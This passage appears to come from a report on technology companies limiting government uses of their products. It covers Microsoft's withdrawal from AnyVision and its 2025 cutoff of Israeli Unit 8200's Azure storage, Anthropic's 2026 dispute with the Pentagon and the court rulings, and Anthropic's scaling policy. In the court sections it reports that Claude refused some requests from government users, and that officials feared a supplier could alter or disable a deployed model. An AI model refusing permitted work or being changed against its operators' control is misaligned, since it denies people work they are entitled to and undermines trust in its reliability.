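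In March 2020 Microsoft and AnyVision announced that the auditors had not found that the software powered a mass surveillance program in the West Bank, although Israel used it at checkpoints for entering and leaving the territory. Microsoft sold its stake anyway. It said it would make no more minority investments in companies that sell face recognition, because a minority shareholder has too little control over how customers use the product.

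Microsoft therefore withdrew without having established a breach. It said it could not supervise AnyVision well enough. That was a sensible reason to leave, but leaving did nothing about the surveillance. AnyVision kept its software and customers, and in 2021 it raised $235 million from other investors.

### Three refusals in one week

In May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Over four days in June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling face recognition, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (2020).

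| Company | Promise | When it would end | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop selling general-purpose face recognition software | No date given | Systems built for a particular customer |
| Amazon | To bar police from using the face recognition in Rekognition, its image analysis service | After one year | Use by groups that search for missing or trafficked children |
| Microsoft | Not to sell face recognition to US police departments | When the country has a national law "grounded in human rights" | Prisons, federal agencies and police abroad |

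The companies gave up little business by making these promises. Smith said that Microsoft was not selling the technology to American police departments at the time, and IBM was a minor supplier. NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which did sell to American police, made no such promise, so police could still buy face recognition.

Smith warned that if every responsible company left the market to "those who are not prepared to take a stance", Black Americans would not be well served. People usually make this argument for staying in a market, but Smith used it to call for a law that would bind everyone. Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that Microsoft was already promoting state bills that would legitimize and expand police face recognition. Both men had a point, because a law with safeguards would restrain less scrupulous suppliers and also let Microsoft start selling.

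A week later the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in 2017 and 2018. Microsoft's promise covered "police departments", which did not clearly include federal agencies such as the DEA.

Congress has not passed a national law, so Microsoft's condition for resuming sales remains unmet. In 2024 the company also barred American police from doing face recognition with Azure OpenAI, its service that rents out OpenAI's models. The same terms prohibited police anywhere from using the service to identify people in real time through body or dashboard cameras, a use close to what the Californian force had asked for.

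Amazon extended its one-year moratorium in 2021 until further notice. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to search images and video for weapons, nudity and other identifying details. Amazon answered that Rekognition has many features besides face comparison and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach of the moratorium. The moratorium does not cover households, and in December 2025 Amazon's subsidiary Ring began offering Americans doorbell cameras that recognize familiar faces.

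IBM's later conduct is the hardest to reconcile with its promise. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million British government contract to build a system that matches fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said the system could not process video and so was unsuitable for picking faces out of a crowd. The contract may be consistent with the wording of the promise, since a system built for one government is arguably not "general purpose". But few readers of the 2020 announcement would have expected IBM to build face matching for a national police database three years later.

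### Phone calls on Dutch servers

A supplier of cloud services such as Azure, which rents out storage and computing power, knows much less about what its customers are doing. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft's products during the war in Gaza. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It had also found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. An outside firm had helped, but Microsoft neither named it nor released its report, according to Fortune.

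On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a joint investigation that made a much more specific allegation about Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the article, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customized area within Azure.

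Before Unit 8200 used Azure, it could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, and people in the unit described the aim as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

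Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several said the project had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when soldiers wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, they found the excuse in the recordings.

Microsoft said that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. On 15 August it hired Covington & Burling, the firm that had examined AnyVision, to investigate.

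### What Microsoft cut off

On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, along with their storage and AI services. He did not name the unit, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. The ministry kept its other Microsoft software and cloud services, including AI translation, and Microsoft continued to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

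By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. It appears to have done so within days of the August article, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes and noted that neither Amazon nor the army had responded to questions about the move. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cutoff had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials have a reason to play down a setback, but the unit did have seven weeks to prepare for the cutoff.

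Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee who helped lead the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that it affected only a few services to one unit. SecurityWeek reported in *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* that the military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. Amnesty International welcomed the move but wanted Microsoft to investigate all its Israeli contracts. Human Rights Watch made a similar demand in *Israel/Palestine* (2025), arguing that the UN's principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft endorses, call for extra checks on customers in a conflict.

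Microsoft replied that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and that it had disabled the services connected with that use. Smith added that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides which products to offer. A general supplier can reasonably respond service by service, because the same ministry may record a whole population's calls and also protect hospitals from hackers. But Microsoft had just discovered that it didn't know which services its customer was misusing, and a supplier needs to know that to respond this way.

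The charge that Microsoft acted late is harder to answer. Its engineers had begun building the system with the unit by early 2022, more than three years before the cutoff. But once The Guardian had published its report, acting fast enough to keep the recordings from being moved elsewhere would have meant locking a government out of its own intelligence files based on a newspaper article. Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, warns in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025) that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cutoffs become common.

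Berger still thinks suppliers are an important check on surveillance, since courts and officials tend to defer to the security services in an emergency. He asks where that check should stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance program itself and not just to the use of Azure for it, perhaps it should also worry about Unit 8200's use of Word and Excel. One possible test is whether the program could run without the product. The unit needed somewhere to store millions of calls, but it could have written its reports in any word processor.

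### The visibility problem

A cloud supplier can see how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which services it buys. It generally does not open the customer's files, and Microsoft promises not to. The promise matters commercially because hospitals and banks would hesitate to put their records on Azure if Microsoft's lawyers could read them whenever somebody made an accusation. But it also means Microsoft has promised not to search customers' files for a use it has banned, and billing records alone can't easily distinguish intercepted calls from the same volume of medical scans.

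In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers, or what the Israeli ministry did on other companies' clouds.

Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources outside Microsoft who had information that the company "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. That limit explains only part of the failure, because Covington's investigators did not open the ministry's files either. They worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and much of that material must have existed in May, when Microsoft said it had found nothing. The May review had concentrated on whether anyone had used the technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the investigators knew what kind of data to look for and in which country, which probably mattered more than any new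 access.

Some employees may also have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to hear exactly what the project was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Unit 8200 had told the managers that it was running out of space and that the files were audio. Some Microsoft staff on the project had served in the unit. An employee with an Israeli security clearance may be legally barred from telling managers in America what a project is for.

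Other employees had objected publicly for more than a year, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that the company fired two employees in October 2024 for organizing an unauthorized vigil at its headquarters. Two more lost their jobs after protests at the company's 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025. In August it fired another four, two of whom had taken part in a sit-in at Smith's office that ended in seven arrests. Microsoft cited serious breaches of company policy and "significant safety concerns" (The National, 2025, *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel*).

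Microsoft needs its staff to speak up because it can't inspect its customers' files. Dismissing people for occupying the president's office is different from punishing someone for reporting a breach, and most companies would do it, but it may still worry colleagues who have doubts about a contract. That autumn Microsoft opened Trusted Technology Review, a channel for employees to report such concerns anonymously, and said its rules against retaliation would apply. The channel could help when an engineer has noticed something, but it will help less when the people who know are bound by a clearance or when nobody at Microsoft has seen the data.

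Microsoft partly got around the problem by disabling the services on the basis of its own records and giving the ministry a chance to show that it had been using them properly. A supplier could write this procedure into its contracts, or require an independent auditor to inspect the files when there is strong evidence of abuse. An intelligence agency would probably refuse the auditor, but the supplier could still suspend the service if its contract allowed it to. Microsoft had kept that freedom, whereas Google and Amazon had accepted limits on it in Project Nimbus.

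### After the cutoff

The investigation continued into 2026 and extended to Microsoft's managers. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a team from headquarters went to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the defense ministry. The team looked into military units other than Unit 8200 and into claims that local managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Alon Haimovich, the head of the Israeli subsidiary, left at the end of May. Several managers in its governance department also left, and Microsoft France took temporary charge of the subsidiary.

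Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) mentions none of this and praises Haimovich for strong growth. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the public should not have to infer the connection between his departure and the investigation. EFF and four other organizations had written to Microsoft on 7 May asking it to publish its findings.

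On 4 June the company released a short account of the investigation but not Covington's report. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the factual findings had not changed since September. It promises closer review of national security contracts before signing, better oversight of foreign security clearances, and periodic checks on whether a customer's work has changed. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the data and that the summary left out the departures in Israel. No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham, as HG reported in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* (2026).

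Reviewing contracts earlier is probably the most useful of these changes. A customer that still wants the service has a reason to answer questions about it, and Microsoft can decline without cutting off a service already in use. Microsoft's face recognition refusals in 2019 worked this way. But Unit 8200's plans for Azure grew over several years, so an initial review would not be enough without the later checks.

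Legal risk may have influenced Microsoft as much as its principles did. Globes reported that the company feared trouble with European regulators because some of the data was stored in Europe. In 2022, Israel's justice ministry had warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses could lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

The direct financial loss was small for a company of Microsoft's size. In 2023 it had expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which works out at less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. It may lose more as the rest of the Israeli military turns to other providers. By May 2026, according to estimates reported by Globes, defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products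 such as desktop software. The ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue it on a smaller scale.

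## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the US Department of War use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department then cut off Anthropic. It could have simply switched to another company's model, but it declared Anthropic a national security risk and tried to stop defense contractors from doing any business with it. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the law allowed this.

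### What the contract allowed

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as its contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic relaxed its usual rules to let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence.

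The two remaining prohibitions were on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. For autonomous warfare, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave the example of a system that identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike by itself. Mass surveillance is harder to define, because an intelligence agency can reach it gradually by combining legal sources of data.

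Anthropic could not enforce either prohibition. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude. The version for national security customers has a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the department to comply, much as Google later did with Gemini.

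The department had not treated these limits as a danger before 2026. While the limits were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it for top secret work.

### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

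Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March. Lin described the private talks as consistently respectful. In an essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

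They met on 24 February, the same day Anthropic published a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

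These two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic's product was too dangerous to use and the other that it was so essential that the government had to force the company to sell it. They make more sense as bargaining, since carrying out either would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the contract.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity"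 with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Claude from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contractors' agreements.

### A refusal, but not an exit

Unlike Google, which declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018 because it no longer wanted to do the work, Anthropic wanted to keep working for the military under the terms already in force. It refused only the new terms, over two possible uses of Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers if it wished. The department chose to end the relationship entirely.

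Anthropic's bid in the drone-swarm contest, which Google quietly left in February, shows how narrow its objection was. Bloomberg reported in March that Anthropic had entered the contest while arguing with the department over autonomous weapons. Under its proposal, Claude would turn a commander's intentions into instructions and coordinate the drones, but would not choose targets or decide when to fire. People could monitor the swarm and stop it. The department did not select the bid.

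Anthropic did not oppose military AI, and the bid was consistent with the wording of its red line, which concerned weapons that attack without a human decision. But the bid suggests that the company was willing to work close to that line. A person who can in principle halt a fast-moving swarm may have little time to do so, and software that coordinates drones well would be useful to someone who later wanted to remove human control.

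### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Language models make mistakes that their developers cannot fully predict, and the risk grows when the models act with little supervision. He told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the possible consequences of an error. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" how the department conducts operations.

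A manufacturer can usually judge what its product is unfit for, so this argument doesn't require Anthropic to have any special moral authority. But like Microsoft's objection to scanning drivers' faces, the argument is temporary, because Anthropic would need another reason to refuse if its model became reliable enough.

The argument about surveillance gets stronger as the models improve. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies may already buy personal data from brokers, and a capable model could do the analysis that once needed a large staff. If the law doesn't address this, a promise to obey it gives little protection. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

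This is a better argument for legislation than for a contract term, because a term in Anthropic's contract binds the department only when it uses Claude. But Congress had not acted, and a supplier that waits for Congress may help build the system in the meantime.

Anthropic also appealed to its identity, telling the court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Bernard Williams's defense of George, the chemist who would not work on weapons, rests on a similar idea, though that defense fits a person better than a company that had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

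### The department's reasons

Hegseth argued mainly that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If officials meant it when they said they wanted neither of the barred uses, the practical difference was small, and the two sides were fighting over who should decide.

Another argument against barring "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare" was that somebody would have to decide what those words covered, possibly during a battle. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the restrictions themselves, but an exception that needs a phone call is a real defect in a military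 contract, because a commander cannot sensibly plan around whether a supplier will answer.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use during an active military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has identified any step the company took to stop it. The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere and better evidence that people inside the company might disagree about what its terms allowed.

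In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued against Lin's decision. It said that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier. Lin agreed that the department was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. To justify anything harsher, the department needed to show that Anthropic was a threat and not just an inconvenient supplier.

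### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. Challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
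| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Similar acts, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Reach | The department's national security systems | An agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required unless national security is urgently at stake |
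| Where to sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

Neither statute lets the Secretary bar defense contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. The government's lawyers conceded in California that this part of Hegseth's announcement had no statutory basis, though they would not agree to an injunction against it.

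### Judge Lin rules for Anthropic

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March pending a full decision, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticizing it.

The department justified the designation solely with a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced it. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin saw this as direct evidence that speech had motivated the designation.

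The facts did not support the memo's technical claims. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, but Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown in a court statement of 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the department did not trust the company, and Lin did not think this was enough to make an American supplier an adversary.

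The department's conduct also made the fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it.

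Officials also skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the statute. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government acted on the allegations without first giving Anthropic a chance to answer them, which Lin found violated the company's right to due process.

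Anthropic lost its separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin said she was not ordering the department to buy anything. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit rules against it

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already refused in April to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. On 25 September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

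Katsas put much more weight than Lin had on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and refuse some tasks. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. He reasoned that this, together with the dispute over the military operation, left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

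The refusals look less serious in Lin's order. The government relied most on an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the designation harmed the company, but he did not see a causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his point that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 while the department gave it more work. Negotiations continued even after Amodei's January essay, and the department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

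The timeline partly supports Katsas. Hegseth had specified on 24 February that a refusal to sign would trigger the designation. But in his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the factors that had raised the risk, which is hard to explain if speech played no part. Probably the refusal and the publicity both mattered. If Anthropic had refused quietly, it might well have lost the contract without being publicly denounced.

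Reports of the dissent conflict. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk, which would be an odd reason to dissent. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the Reason article, says she thought the statute did not authorize the department's action, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. His account fits her remarks in May, when she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

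The disagreement stems partly from the statutes' different wording. Anthropic fits more easily under "any person" who might "manipulate" a product than under an "adversary" who might "subvert" one. But section 4713 also lists sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress was thinking of covert attacks. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to other threats.

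The majority's reading would cover many suppliers, because every large language model is somewhat unpredictable and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed in refusing to sign the Pentagon's terms. If the ruling stands, a company that refuses a term the government considers essential can lose its subcontracts across the department as well as the contract under negotiation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what could make them a supply chain risk.

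On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

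As long as both decisions stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may buy Claude, and defense contractors may use it in unrelated business.

### What rival companies did

xAI agreed in February to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for any lawful purpose, shortly before Hegseth met Amodei. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's order. The department thus had two replacements within hours of its deadline.

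OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines and had found a better way to protect them. Its contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. The contract also cited existing surveillance laws and barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud setup, keep control of their safety systems and involve its own security-cleared engineers.

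The weapons clause depended heavily on rules that the department partly writes itself. OpenAI answered that the contract fixed the rules in force at signing, so later changes could not loosen them. Even so, the clause did not prohibit any autonomous weapon that those rules allowed. The surveillance clause had the weakness Amodei had complained about, because bulk analysis of purchased data could be legal.

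After strong criticism, including from its own staff, OpenAI amended the surveillance terms within days. The new text barred the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covered personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

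This was a substantial improvement, since it addressed the gap in the law that worried Anthropic most. The word "intentionally" still allows an agency to gather data on Americans while looking for something else. Anthropic's refusal probably helped bring about the amendment, because it had made the two red lines front-page news just as OpenAI signed. The effect did not last long. Google's agreement in April contained only the weaker statement that the military "should not" use its models in these ways.

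OpenAI's terms are also a problem for the government's case. OpenAI kept control of safety systems that can refuse a request, and the department did not call it a supply chain risk. A defender of the department could reply that OpenAI had at least accepted the lawful-use term, so OpenAI and the department agreed about what the model should do. But the department can infer little about how either model will behave from a difference in contract terms.

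In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of its messaging "straight up lies". He later apologized for the tone. Altman publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic even as his company took over some of its work.

Employees of the rival companies supported Anthropic more openly. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to keep the same two limits, and a group from both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the company's agreement with the department. No rival refused the department's terms as a result.

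### What the refusal cost

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. In its court filings, the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In the model at the start of this report, the government had raised L, the income a lab loses by withdrawing, from at most $200 million to several billion.

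The damage began immediately. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences of dealing with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Law firms advised defense contractors to reconsider their dealings with the company.

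Most of these figures and examples come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to stress its losses because it was asking a court for protection. But the government did not dispute the evidence about customers, and argued instead that Anthropic was thriving.

According to Lin's order, the government cited reports from April and June 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing. The government added that the company's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts.

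The refusal may even have won Anthropic some customers, since Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the weekend after the deadline. But a free download brings in no money by itself, and it would be a mistake to credit much of the growth to the dispute.

The growth also does not show that the punishment was harmless. Lin gave the reports little weight because they came after her injunction of 26 March had blocked the widest measures. From then on, Anthropic was subject to the narrower designation under section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit had left in force. Growth under those conditions cannot show what would have happened if every defense contractor had dropped Claude. The order requiring them to do so was in force for less than a month, and many contractors were still working out what it meant.

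Anthropic could also afford to pay for two lawsuits and wait months for the results, because it had a popular product and its customers mostly did not depend on the Pentagon. A smaller lab that earned most of its income from defense contractors might have gone out of business before any judge ruled.

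## Anthropic's commitment to pause training, 2023 to 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses of Claude, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever it lacked the safeguards to keep them safe. It had made this pause commitment in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the commitment with promises that mostly depend on what rival developers do. Less than nine months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the policy did not require it to stop training.

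### How the first policy worked

Under the first RSP, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, and if a model had one, it would need stricter safeguards. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and the scheme resembled the graded containment that biologists adopted after Asilomar. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

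The tests had to warn of a dangerous ability before it emerged. Anthropic therefore planned to test whenever a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also wanted a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and one that would be dangerous. Because that buffer was larger than the growth allowed between tests, a model that had just passed should not have become dangerous before the next test.

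Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards sooner and encourage other companies to copy it. Both happened to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

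Anthropic reviewed its own compliance when it issued version 2.0 in October 2024. It admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold buffer. These were minor lapses, and few companies would have published them. Anthropic responded to the first by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and to the last by dropping the fixed buffer. It had good technical reasons for both changes, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could measure the buffer reliably. But they also show that when Anthropic missed its own standard, it was free to change the standard instead of its conduct.

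### Two escape clauses

Versions 1 and 2 both let Anthropic relax its promise because of others' actions, but the wording changed a great deal between them.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2, October 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" | "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" |
| What that actor must be doing | Scaling so recklessly that "imminent global catastrophe" is likely | About to pass a capability threshold, or past it, without equivalent safeguards, and so posing a serious risk to the world |
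| What Anthropic could do | "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" | "lower the Required Safeguards" |
| What it would owe in return | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |

The first clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", and only if AI would help defend against the bad actor, so an ordinary commercial rival would hardly have qualified. Under the second clause, a rival with a dangerous model and poor safeguards could have been enough to trigger it.

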